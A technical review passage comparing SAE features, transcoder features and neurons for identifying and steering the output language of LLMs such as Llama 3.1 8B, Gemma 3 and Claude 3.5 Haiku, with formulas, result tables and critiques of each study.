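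In a translation test by Wong and colleagues, LDA steered much worse than the difference in means in two Gemma models but about as well in Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the probes' nearly perfect detection did not lead to good control, and the same can happen with features.

### What the SAE direction contained

The SAE method in *CLaS-Bench* did not use a "French feature". The researchers encoded 10 million tokens per language, averaged the activation of every feature and subtracted the source-language averages from the target-language averages. They scaled the resulting list, Δz, to length 1, added α times that to the feature activations, decoded the result and put the reconstruction error back. Written out, the error term cancels the original reconstruction, which leaves

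x′ = x + α W_dec Δz / ‖Δz‖

This is ordinary steering with a fixed vector. The vector is also closely related to the plain difference in means. Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error e, so averaging over the same tokens gives

v = W_dec Δz + Δe

where Δe is the difference between the average errors in the two languages. The SAE direction is therefore the plain difference in means without the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Passing v through the dictionary can discard some of the language signal, but it does not isolate the language features, because any feature that differs between the corpora remains in the sum.

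The experiment therefore tests this recipe fairly, but it is a poor test of whether a few well-chosen features can control the output language. It was also limited to the five layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for which SAEs were available. The strength may have been too low as well, since the paper reports the best results at layer 25 with α = 15 but lists α = 5 among its final settings.

The scores look more like the result of a weak intervention than of a damaging one. Relevance was 74%, so the model usually gave a usable answer, but not in the target language. For Tibetan, Georgian, Maltese and Swahili, forcing was 3.2%, about the same as the share of prompts already in the target language (one in 32, or 3.1%), so the intervention had essentially no effect.

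### Choosing features with random tokens

LangFIR (language feature identification via random-token filtering), the method of Wong and colleagues, adds the selection step. It starts from the observation that most features active on French text respond to punctuation, spacing and other general properties of text rather than to French. A string of random tokens should activate these features too.

The researchers take 100 sentences in the target language and, for each one, draw a random sequence of about the same length from the model's vocabulary. A feature counts as active on a sequence if it fires on at least one token. They collect the features that are active on at least a share τ of the real sentences, and remove those that are active on at least the same share of the random sequences:

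S_specific = S_language \ S_random

With τ = 1, a feature must be active in every sentence to enter the first set. In Llama 3.1 8B, the filter removed nearly all candidates and typically left fewer than five features per language. The method needs no text in any other language, whereas LAPE and the monolinguality score depend on comparing languages.

To steer, Wong and colleagues add up the directions of the remaining features, each weighted by its average activation on target-language text:

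v = Σ_j mean(z_j) d_j

They sometimes keep only the strongest one or two. They then scale v to length 1 and add it at one layer.

The filter uses random token sequences rather than text in other languages, so a feature shared by Spanish and Portuguese could pass it for both. Replacing the random sequences with text from the other eleven languages in the steering test raised accuracy × BLEU by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so random tokens were almost as good a filter as multilingual text.

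Wong and colleagues repeated Deng and colleagues' ablation test in Llama, removing the top two features for one language at a time. They measured cross-entropy on 100 sentences per language that they had not used to select the features. Removing the features for Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese raised cross-entropy substantially in that language and barely changed it in the others. Removing the English features had almost no effect. The increases were generally larger in later layers, though less so for Chinese.

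This is further evidence that removing features can do narrow damage, but the test included no pair of languages as close as French and Spanish, for which Deng and colleagues found a shared feature. Wong and colleagues also did not project out the difference in means or switch off neurons, so the test does not show that removing features does narrower damage than either of those methods.

### Steering with a few selected features

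The main steering test used Kojima's translation task, which leaves the target language unnamed, and covered twelve languages, three datasets and three models without instruction tuning. The researchers built the vectors from 100 sentence pairs per language, except that LangFIR used only the target-language sentences. They tuned the settings on 20 other examples in each of four languages and tested on 100 more per language. They calculated BLEU only on outputs in the right language, then multiplied it by language accuracy.

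| Model | LangFIR | Difference in means | SAE difference in means | Prompt naming the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.5 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.6 | 23.9 | 23.2 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 34.7 |
| Average | 21.8 | 20.5 | 14.2 | 30.8 |

LangFIR was the best steering method on average, but it beat the difference in means by only 1.3 points, and both were far behind a prompt that named the language. LangFIR's lead may partly come from tuning, because it had two extra settings to adjust, τ and the number of features.

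LangFIR's advantage was in translation quality more than in control of the output language. In Gemma 3 4B and Llama, it produced the right language less often than the difference in means did (72% against 85%, and 68% against 74%), but its successful outputs had higher BLEU scores. Some of that may be a selection effect, since scoring only the successes makes a method look better if it succeeds mainly on easy sentences. In an extreme case, LangFIR received a BLEU score of 100 for Portuguese on one dataset where only 1% of its outputs, a single sentence, were in Portuguese.

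LangFIR's accuracy also varied more across languages than that of the difference in means. In Llama, LangFIR averaged more than 94% accuracy for Spanish, French and German but less than 13% for Vietnamese and Dutch. The lowest average for the difference in means was 48%, for Polish. A method that relies on one or two features can fail completely when it picks the wrong ones or finds none.

The results table has no neuron baseline, although the paper discusses neuron methods as earlier work. The closest method in the table, by Zhong and colleagues, overwrites 200 to 600 individual coordinates of the residual stream. It averaged 10.3 with parallel text and 6.8 without it. These coordinates are not neurons, so the result does not show how well LAPE neurons would have performed.

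On a second task, the model had to read an English passage and answer a question about it in another language. Wong and colleagues measured F1, which is higher when the answer shares more words with a reference and lower when words are missing or extra. LangFIR averaged 19.4, the difference in means 18.9, the SAE difference in means 15.6 and prompting 10.8. The unmodified models scored 13.2 without being asked for another language, perhaps because names and numbers often match across languages. In Gemma 3 4B, the SAE difference in means scored highest, with 22.5 against 20.0 for LangFIR, so selecting features did not always help.

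### What happens without the filter

Wong and colleagues repeated the translation test in Llama without removing the features that fire on random tokens. Even after they retuned the other settings, accuracy fell from about 79% by a factor of about 18, so the model wrote in the target language about 4% of the time. BLEU halved, and accuracy × BLEU fell by a factor of about 19.

The reason is probably that an average over French text alone consists mostly of what all text has in common. Adding it does not move the model from English toward French. A difference in means subtracts the common part, and LangFIR filters it out. The experiment therefore shows that a method using only one language needs some way to remove the common part, but not that every direction made from unselected features will fail.

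The SAE difference in means is a better test of that, because it already subtracts the source language. In the two Gemma models, it scored within a point of the plain difference in means, which suggests that the dictionaries reconstructed most of the language signal. In Llama, it scored 4.7, against 22.2 for the plain version. If the two methods used similar layers and strengths, the formula above implies that the missing part, Δe, mattered a great deal.

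LangFIR scored 23.4 on Llama with features from the same dictionary, Llama Scope. The dictionary therefore contains directions that can control the language, but summing all its features obscures them. As few as one feature worked nearly as well as the full selected set, and ten sentences were enough to find it.

### SAEs trained on many languages

Another possible reason for weak results is that most open SAEs are trained mainly on English text, so they may have few features for other languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests this by training two sets of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, one on English Wikipedia and the other on equal shares of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. Both sets had the same architecture, training settings and amount of text.

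The steering method again used an SAE difference in means without selecting features, this time comparing each language with all the others. The prompt asked the model to translate an English sentence into one language, such as German, while the vector steered it toward another, such as Arabic. This is harder than steering when the prompt names no target language, because the vector has to override the prompt's instruction.

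The table shows one layer for each model. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text into small pieces so that it works in any script. COMET is a neural network's estimate of translation quality.

| Model and layer | SAE | Language accuracy | spBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 21 languages | 54.4% | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | English only | 52.2% | 24.9 | 73.2 |
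| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | Gemma Scope | 45.0% | 15.7 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 21 languages | 57.0% | 22.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | English only | 60.9% | 21.0 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Llama Scope | 0.1% | 0.0 | 2.7 |

The matched comparison only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that multilingual training consistently improves control and quality. In Gemma, the multilingual SAE gained about two points of accuracy and almost nothing in quality. In Llama, it gained 1.5 points of spBLEU but lost four points of accuracy.

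The large gap is between the new SAEs and the open ones. The language of the training text can't explain most of it, because the new English-only SAEs also did far better than Llama Scope. The cause could be the architecture, the training procedure or the steering strength. The researchers used one strength for all SAEs in a model, and a strength that suits one SAE may be wrong for another.

Results on a summarisation task were more mixed. With Gemma at layer 14, accuracy was 48% for the multilingual SAE, 43% for the English-only one and 58% for Gemma Scope. With Llama at layer 15, accuracy was 44% for the English-only SAE and 30% for the multilingual one. The study did not test neurons or steering with a plain difference in means.

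### A rule for choosing the layer

*Multilingual Steering by Design* also proposes a way to choose the layer before running any steering experiments. For each language, the researchers compute the difference between its average activation and the average over all the others. They calculate the correlation between every pair of these vectors and take the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each of its main axes. Then

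multilinguality = λ_max / Σ λ

separability = 1 − multilinguality

The rule selects layers where both are about 0.5, on the theory that steering needs structure that languages share and information that distinguishes them. It selected layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and layers 13 to 15 in Llama.

The names of the two scores are somewhat misleading. Multilinguality measures how much of the difference between languages lies along a single axis, not how much the languages share. With only two languages, each vector is the opposite of the other, so their correlation is −1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Multilinguality is therefore 1 and separability is 0, however distinct the languages are. With 21 languages spaced evenly in all directions, multilinguality is only 0.05.

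The rule may still be useful in practice, but the evidence for it is limited. The study tested only five layers per model. In Gemma, the rule selected layers 14 and 23. Layer 14 gave the best translations, but at layer 23 accuracy with the multilingual SAE was only 24%. The fixed strength could also have favoured earlier layers, since *CLaS-Bench* found that later layers need stronger steering. In Llama, the multilingual SAE had almost no effect at layer 25, but *CLaS-Bench* varied the strength and found that layer 25 was the best of its five SAE layers. Wong and colleagues' tuning usually chose layer 18 in Llama for both LangFIR and the difference in means, so a broad range of layers may work.

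### Training data or feature selection

Feature selection probably explains more of the weak SAE results than the language of the training text. Selecting features raised accuracy × BLEU from 4.7 to 23.4 in Llama, whereas switching from English to multilingual training text raised or lowered accuracy and spBLEU by only a few points. But selection added only 0.8 and 3.4 points in the two Gemma models, so it seems to matter most when the dictionary represents languages badly. *CLaS-Bench* used a different set of Llama SAEs, so it is unknown how much selection would have raised its SAE score.

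Whether features or neurons do better can depend on how each is used. In Zwirner and colleagues' test, a single selected feature easily beat overwritten neurons, whereas in *CLaS-Bench* the sum over all features lost to a stronger neuron method. The tasks and models also differed, so the two results do not contradict each other. A direct test would compare selected features with the stronger neuron method on the same questions.

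Even well-chosen features only roughly matched the difference in means at steering. LangFIR's clearest practical advantage is that it needs a few sentences in one language and no translations. If a researcher already has text in both languages, these results give little reason to train a dictionary to control the output language.

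## Language features in Claude and in open cross-layer transcoders

The language features in the removal and steering experiments mostly came from SAEs trained on the residual stream, which has no neurons. Transcoders allow a more direct comparison with neurons because they learn to reproduce the output of the feed-forward block. Anthropic used them to study what determines the language of an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released in October 2024. A later study trained them on open multilingual models.

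### Features and neurons as replacement parts

Researchers can replace a block's neurons with transcoder features and check whether the model still behaves the same way. An SAE doesn't allow this test because it only reconstructs an activation that the model has already computed.

Transcoders also make it easier to trace how one feature affects another. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The effect of one SAE feature on another across a block therefore depends on everything else in the input. Between two transcoder features, the direct connection is a fixed number:

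V = d · e

Here d is the direction that the earlier feature adds to the residual stream, and e is the direction that the later feature responds to. If V is 0.5 and the earlier feature's activation is 4, the earlier feature adds 2 to the later feature's input, ignoring the rescaling that the model applies between layers.

Templeton and colleagues made an earlier, less direct comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that most SAE features have no closely matching neuron, but this doesn't show which kind of unit better performs the model's computation. Their sample also covered features of all kinds, not just language features.

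Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders and ordinary per-layer ones on an 18-layer model, then tested how well a small number of active units could replace a whole block. They used the model's own neurons as a baseline. Because the full set of neurons would reproduce the model exactly, they set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds.

Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for this model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When these features replaced the neurons, the model's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. To exclude easy cases, the researchers tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on reconstruction, sparsity and two automated measures of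 interpretability. Both did substantially better than the thresholded neurons, whose results are plotted without exact figures.

A simple threshold may understate what neurons can do. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the output along some direction and 1,000 others add 0.01 each, for a total of 15. A threshold that keeps only the strong neuron preserves a third of the output, while a transcoder can learn one feature that adds all 15. This is an advantage of features, but a better way of choosing the neurons, or of filling in for the missing ones, could have narrowed the gap. Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers can still learn something useful by tracing circuits with neurons. Their comparison covered general text, so it doesn't show whether features are better units for language.

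### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one case, they gave the model English, French and Chinese versions of an unfinished sentence about the opposite of "small". Each version stops after an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be a word for "large" in the same language.

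For each prompt they built an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They removed the features with little influence and grouped the rest by hand according to their role. The three graphs had much the same structure:

- Features for small size are active on "small", "petit" or "小".
- At the end of the sentence, features for antonyms influence the model's attention, and features for "large" become active.
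- Separately, features in the first few layers track the language. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in text of one language, and others to the beginning of a document in that language.
- The language features and the "large" features together promote the right word.

Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three graphs. A feature can be active in three languages but influence the answer much more in one of them.

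The attribution graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they show what information it moves but not why. This leaves out an important step, because the antonym features seem to help turn "small" into "large" by changing where the model attends.

### Changing the language and keeping the meaning

An attribution graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, so it provides only hypotheses about how the model itself works. To test these hypotheses, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated another in its place.

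| What they changed | Features suppressed | Features activated | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym | Synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Meaning of the word | Small size | Heat | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | The prompt's language | Another language | A word for "large" in the other language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but worked in all three languages. This is good evidence that the features for meaning are shared, since features tied to English should not have produced suitable French and Chinese words. The third edit is evidence that the language features are separate, because it changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

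For the synonym edit, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation on an ordinary synonym prompt. The edit began to work at about four times in each language, which is still far outside the normal range. It may need such high activations because the transcoder captures only part of what the model uses. If its features carried a quarter of the synonym signal, for example, they would need four times their usual activation to supply all of it. Lindsey and colleagues do not discuss the strength of the language swap in the text.

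The language swap comes closer to precise control than the steering experiments in Gemma and Llama, where the output was often in the right language but had poor content. However, the swap was tested only on the next word. In a longer answer, the model would have to stay in the new language while the prompt was still in the old one. The swap also replaced a group of features, so it doesn't show that a single feature controls the language.

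The prompts are not a random sample either. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present cases where it worked. The experiment shows that such a mechanism exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how often the model uses it.

Lindsey and colleagues did not repeat the swap with neurons, so their paper does not compare the effects of features and neurons on language in Claude. A group of neurons might have changed "large" to "grand" just as well. Features did better than neurons in Ameisen and colleagues' general test, but that result cannot replace a direct comparison on language.

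### Early features with late effects

Chou and colleagues found that adding SAE features in early layers of Gemma 2 had almost no effect on the output language. In Claude, swapping features from the first few layers was enough to change it. Where each kind of feature acts may explain the difference. An SAE feature added at layer 3 changes the residual stream only there, and later layers can counteract the change. A cross-layer feature also writes to later layers, so replacing it can intervene on many layers at once.

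The task may matter too. The features in Claude respond to a quotation mark or the beginning of a document, where a certain language is often expected. They may be less useful in the middle of a paragraph.

### How much the languages share

To see whether shared features are common, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature active anywhere in each paragraph. For each pair of languages, they measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, as Karne later did for scripts, and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

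Features overlapped most across languages in the middle layers and were much more language-specific near the beginning and end of the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two languages written in the Latin alphabet. Anthropic says in a plain-language summary of the research that the shared proportion was more than twice the smaller model's.

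English still has a special role. The multilingual features for "large" often promote the English words more strongly than those of other languages. Answers in French or Chinese depend more on features specific to one word in one language. The features for an English quotation mark work partly by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress the English word, which is called double inhibition. For example, one of them most strongly inhibits a feature that makes words for "large" more likely in Romance languages and less likely in English. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the model's default output language.

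A default language makes ablation results harder to interpret. If a model writes English when nothing indicates another language, removing its English features may do little damage even though it processes English well. This could explain why removing English features from Llama had almost no effect in Wong and colleagues' test, although Llama may not work the same way as Claude.

### Open models with controlled training data

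Outsiders cannot train a transcoder on Claude or control what went into its training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, avoided both problems by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four GPT-2-style models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters and were trained on web text. Four smaller models had 4 layers and were trained on simple stories translated into all five languages. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90% of the training data, and the other languages shared the rest equally. A ninth model was trained without English. The researchers also included Llama 3.2 1B as a check on a model they had not trained.

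They scored each feature with an entropy much like LAPE, but counted the 16-token sequences in which a feature was active at least once rather than individual tokens. They rescaled the score to run from 0 for one language to 1 for an even spread across languages. In the 12-layer models, features were more language-specific near the beginning and end and more multilingual in the middle, whatever the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with its most multilingual features in layers 5 and 6, so training mostly on English can't be the only cause of the shared middle layers. The 4-layer models lacked this pattern, perhaps because they were too shallow.

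This agrees with the findings in Claude and with those of Tang and colleagues, who found most language-specific neurons in the first and last few layers. Language seems to matter most in similar layers whether we study features or neurons, so this pattern alone is no reason to prefer features.

### A few features that are almost always on

The clearest language features in these models were in the last layers. In the model with 20% English, a few features were active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their language. The tokens they missed were mostly at the beginning of a sequence, where English, French and German can still look alike. Most features active on more than 5% of all tokens were specific to a language. When English dominated the training data, it had fewer of these features than the other languages did, which fits the idea that the model treats English as a default.

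A feature that is active on nearly every French token is more sensitive than the Arabic feature in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, which missed a common prefix. But the French feature may be less specific. Harrasse and colleagues call a feature language-specific if it is active on at least 3% of all tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are in one language. Up to half of those sequences could therefore be in the other four languages.

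The paper reports that 77 to 84% of the features specific to another language are also specific to English, and that the other languages share even more with each other. This is almost impossible under the stated definition, because a feature can be specific to both French and English only if exactly half of its sequences are French and the other half English. The researchers presumably used a different rule for these figures, so the figures are not good evidence for or against clean detection.

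### Suppressing one language and adding another

Harrasse and colleagues then tested whether the late-layer features control the output. They set the features for one language to zero and added those for another, using the activations from a translation of the prompt. In one example, the model had to complete a sentence listing the seasons in English, French or German.

The intervention substantially improved the rank of the target-language word among the model's possible next tokens. But the researchers add that getting exactly the right word usually required changing more features or trying a range of strengths. A word can rise from 500th place to second without appearing in the output. Xie and colleagues had the same problem with neurons, which made target-language tokens more probable but often not the most probable.

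The paper concludes that such interventions "can reliably shift the model's output language", but this result doesn't establish reliability. A change in rank on selected prompts is evidence that the features have a causal effect, but it doesn't measure how often the intervention succeeds. The experiment also has no matching intervention on neurons, so it can't show that features give stronger control than neurons do.

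Other experiments in the study separate a model's choice of language from its ability to find the answer. The model trained on 90% English failed when asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic. Its attribution graph lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages, and adding that group produced the correct Arabic answer. The added features supplied meaning, and strengthening an Arabic feature alone might not have been enough. The researchers searched over strengths from 1 to 30 for added features and from −30 to −1 for suppressed ones, so the result shows that a successful setting exists, not that a typical one would work.

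They also continued training a model on Arabic, German or Chinese alone and adapted the transcoder to the resulting model. The features that changed most were in the last layers, and many of them came to promote words in that language more strongly. This supports the idea that late features help produce a language, though further training also changes much else.

### Whether the circuits are real

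According to Harrasse and colleagues, the late features get their information about language linearly from early features and from the tokens. Part of this linearity follows from the method, because an attribution graph freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling between layers, which makes every direct connection linear. The graph can therefore show where the information comes from, but not that the original model processes it linearly.

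The circuits that cross-layer transcoders show may also be misleading. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a small model that performs logical operations and whose true workings the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced the model's multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same output. The usual sparsity penalties encouraged this, and the study reports preliminary signs of similar discrepancies in real language models.

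This could affect language features. Suppose a model uses an early French feature to activate a middle one, which activates a late one, which promotes "grand". A cross-layer transcoder can represent the same output with the early feature alone, by letting it write to all the later layers. Using one active feature instead of three lowers the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues report a similar example. In per-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version contains no such exchange.

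This is a problem for claims about the steps between reading a language and writing it, but less so for the language swap in Claude, because there the researchers observed the original model's answer.

Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute and storage to train. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for Llama 3.2 1B with about 65,000 features in each of 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors, and the stored activations would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression. Neurons are already part of the model, so features have to be noticeably better to justify the extra resources.

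### The case for neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), of Transluce and Stanford University, dispute the assumption that neurons are poor units for analysing circuits in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. The model had to prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent", including when other nouns separated the subject from the verb.

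They chose neurons by estimating each one's effect on the answer. The estimate multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the neuron's approximate influence on the verb:

attribution = (activation on original − activation on altered sentence) × influence

If a neuron's activation falls from 2 to 0.5 when "parents" becomes "parent", and each unit of activation raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by 0.3, its attribution is 0.45. The researchers kept the neurons with the highest attributions and set the rest to their average activation.

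They then measured the difference between the logits of the two verbs, m. Faithfulness compares m with only the circuit intact to m in the full model, taking m with every neuron averaged as the zero point:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron set to its average value, and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit averaged and everything else intact, so its ideal value is 0.

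About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, roughly matching SAE features from Llama Scope. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, though the count of 200 treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. Arora and colleagues give two reasons for the poor reputation of neurons. The first is that earlier comparisons used the block's output coordinates, which are not neurons and do not have a privileged basis, and circuits made from them were about 100 times as large. The second is that a common method of estimating attributions is noisy.

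The first criticism doesn't apply to Ameisen and colleagues, who used neurons. But they kept the neurons with high activations instead of those that mattered to a particular answer, and set the rest to zero instead of to their average activations. In the earlier example of 1,000 weak neurons that together add 10, setting them to zero loses all 10. If they add 8 on average on other text, setting them to their averages loses only 2.

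The two studies also differ in that one tested a replacement for the feed-forward blocks, which has to work on any text, and the other tested a circuit for a single task, verb agreement. A few neurons can be enough for that task even if each also has unrelated functions in other contexts. Arora and colleagues compared the neurons with SAE features in this test, so the result doesn't show that neurons match transcoders.

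They also used neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reproduce another of the Claude case studies. The prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains a given city, such as Dallas, so the model must identify Texas before it can answer "Austin". Small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing their activations changed the answer. This makes it plausible that neurons could also reproduce the language swap.

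The same procedure would test neurons directly against transcoder features. A researcher could take the English and French versions of the "small" prompt, find the neurons that most influence whether the model answers "large" or "grand", and replace their values with those from the other prompt. The researcher could then do the same with transcoder features chosen by the same rule. If both interventions changed the answer equally often, the next step would be to check how much each disturbed other French and English text. Neurons would probably disturb it more if they are more polysemantic.

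The difference between language features and language-specific neurons may be small in the last layers. Much of the transcoder activity there comes from the neuron-like features that Shabalin and Piotrowski identified, and Harrasse and colleagues found their most active language features in those layers too. Some of those language features may be little more than neurons with a threshold. Comparing the features' input and output directions with those of individual neurons would show whether they are.

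## An English default that sparse features do not capture in Gemma 3

Most of the successful steering experiments started from an English prompt and switched the model to another language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, did the reverse in Gemma 3 4B, making it translate into English when the prompt asked for a different language. Copying a single vector from another prompt usually produced the switch, but adding or removing the features that appeared to represent the languages had no measurable effect.

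### Copying one vector between prompts

Qian and Scherrer used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Each prompt contains five example translations and a sentence to translate, and ends with the target language's name and a colon. For each test, they found a sentence that Gemma translates well in one direction and badly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. The two prompts have the same content because their sentences are translations of each other.

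The researchers copied the residual stream vector at the final colon of the successful prompt into the same position in the failing prompt, one layer at a time. Each edit happened once, just before the model wrote its first token. The rest of the failing prompt, including the five examples, still called for Chinese.

If the output becomes a good English sentence, the vector might have supplied the meaning of the sentence or only a signal to write English. To tell these apart, the researchers compared four sources for the vector, which they call donors:

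- The matched donor comes from the same sentence in the successful direction.
- The shuffled donor comes from a different sentence in that direction.
- The mean donor is the average over all the successful prompts, rescaled to a typical length.
- The mean-difference donor is the average over the successful prompts minus the average over the failing ones. It is added to the existing vector, while the other three replace it.

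Only the matched donor contains information about the particular sentence. The mean difference is computed the same way as DiffMean in the earlier steering experiments, but at a single token position.

### English first, then content

In six of the 22 pairs of translation directions, the donor's target language was English and the failing prompt's was another language. The table shows how much each donor raised the output's chrF++ score against the correct English translation. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures similarity by counting shared words and short character sequences.

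| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

A vector from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence, so the donors supplied the language at layer 16, not the content of the sentence. The model still had the sentence in its prompt.

Content began to transfer one layer later, at layer 17. When both directions had the same target language, the matched donor at that layer raised chrF++ by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the matched donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the shuffled and mean donors stayed near 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. The content transferred on this test may be only the letter of the chosen answer,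 since the vector comes from the point where the model is about to write that letter.

Languages other than English mostly became transferable at layers 22 to 24, and transferred less reliably than English. At best, the matched donor switched 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12% from Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian) to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian.

The better evidence for an English default is that other requested languages transfer much later than English. The patching result for English is not enough by itself, because the donor's prompt asked for English. Qian and Scherrer also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. During translation from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to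 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. The model seems to lean towards English before it produces Nynorsk, though the English source sentence may contribute to this. The term "English default" may also be too narrow, since the paper's appendix describes the early signal as a default towards English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script.

### What the features failed to do

Qian and Scherrer encoded the same vectors with SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, to test whether a few features account for the switch. They ranked the features by how well they separated the two directions and inspected the texts that activated each one most strongly. This left three to seven features per layer that clearly matched a language. They then removed the features of the original target language, added those of English, or did both.

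At the layer where the switch first appears, the matched, mean and mean-difference donors put 76–97% of outputs into English. With the features, the share stayed at 0–5%, the same as with no intervention. Using up to 100 features, quadrupling the strength or shrinking the dictionary from 262,000 features to 16,000 did not help. The donor results vary within the paper. At exactly layer 16, the matched donor produced English in only 39% of outputs for one pair, though this is still far above the result for features.

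The researchers then measured how much of the switch direction the features could represent at all. Let r be the mean difference at a layer and X_k the matrix whose columns are the directions of the k top-ranked features. The measure is

R²_k = 1 − min_β ‖r − X_k β‖² / ‖r‖²

where β is a list of weights, one per feature. The formula finds the weighted sum of features closest to r and reports the share of r's squared length that it accounts for. A value of 1 means the features can build r exactly, and 0 means they are all at right angles to it.

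With 50 features, the average was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The features therefore describe r worst at the layers where the switch to English appears. Doubling the number of features raised the layer 15 average only to 0.54. The dip is uneven across pairs, however, with a standard deviation of 0.27 at layer 15.

A value of 0.48 is well above chance, since fifty random directions in Gemma's 2,560-dimensional residual stream would account for about 50/2,560, or 2%. Adding the best-fitting sum would move an activation 48% of the way along r, and doubling its strength would cover most of the remaining distance. Qian and Scherrer do not report trying this. Their interventions used features that a person could recognise as belonging to a language, so the experiment is stronger evidence against those features than against every combination of features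 in the dictionary.

Another of their experiments narrows down where the signal might be. They divided the features active in each donor vector into shared ones, which were active for at least 90% of the sentences in a pair, and sentence-specific ones. Subtracting the sentence-specific part at layer 16 kept the switch to English and improved the translations by 4.6 points. From layer 17 onward, the same subtraction made the translations worse. The switch therefore doesn't depend on the sentence-specific features. The signal could be spread over the shared features or lie in the reconstruction error, which the subtraction leaves in place. Patching in each part alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

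### Nynorsk and Swedish

Close pairs of languages showed the opposite pattern. At layers 24 and 25, the top 50 features accounted for 0.91–0.95 of the direction between Nynorsk and Swedish and between Ukrainian and Russian. Adding or removing features at these layers did not change the output language, but even patching in the matched donor switched only 6–7% of outputs, compared with 0–3% without a patch.

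Qian and Scherrer conclude that sparse features can describe a language without giving causal control over it. The evidence is stronger for English, where a dense vector succeeded and the features failed, than for the close pairs, where both failed and the test could not have shown an advantage for either.

The Swedish features may still matter at other positions or when an intervention lasts longer. A single edit before the first token is unlikely to separate two languages that often begin a sentence with the same word, such as "Han", which means "he" in both Nynorsk and Swedish. After that word, the model can follow the unmodified prompt and continue in Nynorsk, which is much harder after an English first word.

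### Two replications and the limit on them

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The three stages occurred in the same order, although in Llama the switch to English built up over several layers and overlapped more with the content.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | Layer 16 | Layer 18 | Layer 13 |
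| Content | Layer 17 | Layer 19 | Layer 14 |
| Specific other language | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 24 |
| English outputs, dense donors | 76–97% | 50–79% | – |
| English outputs, features | 0–5% | About 0% | Not tested |
| Reconstruction fidelity | 0.90–0.96 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.26–0.55 |

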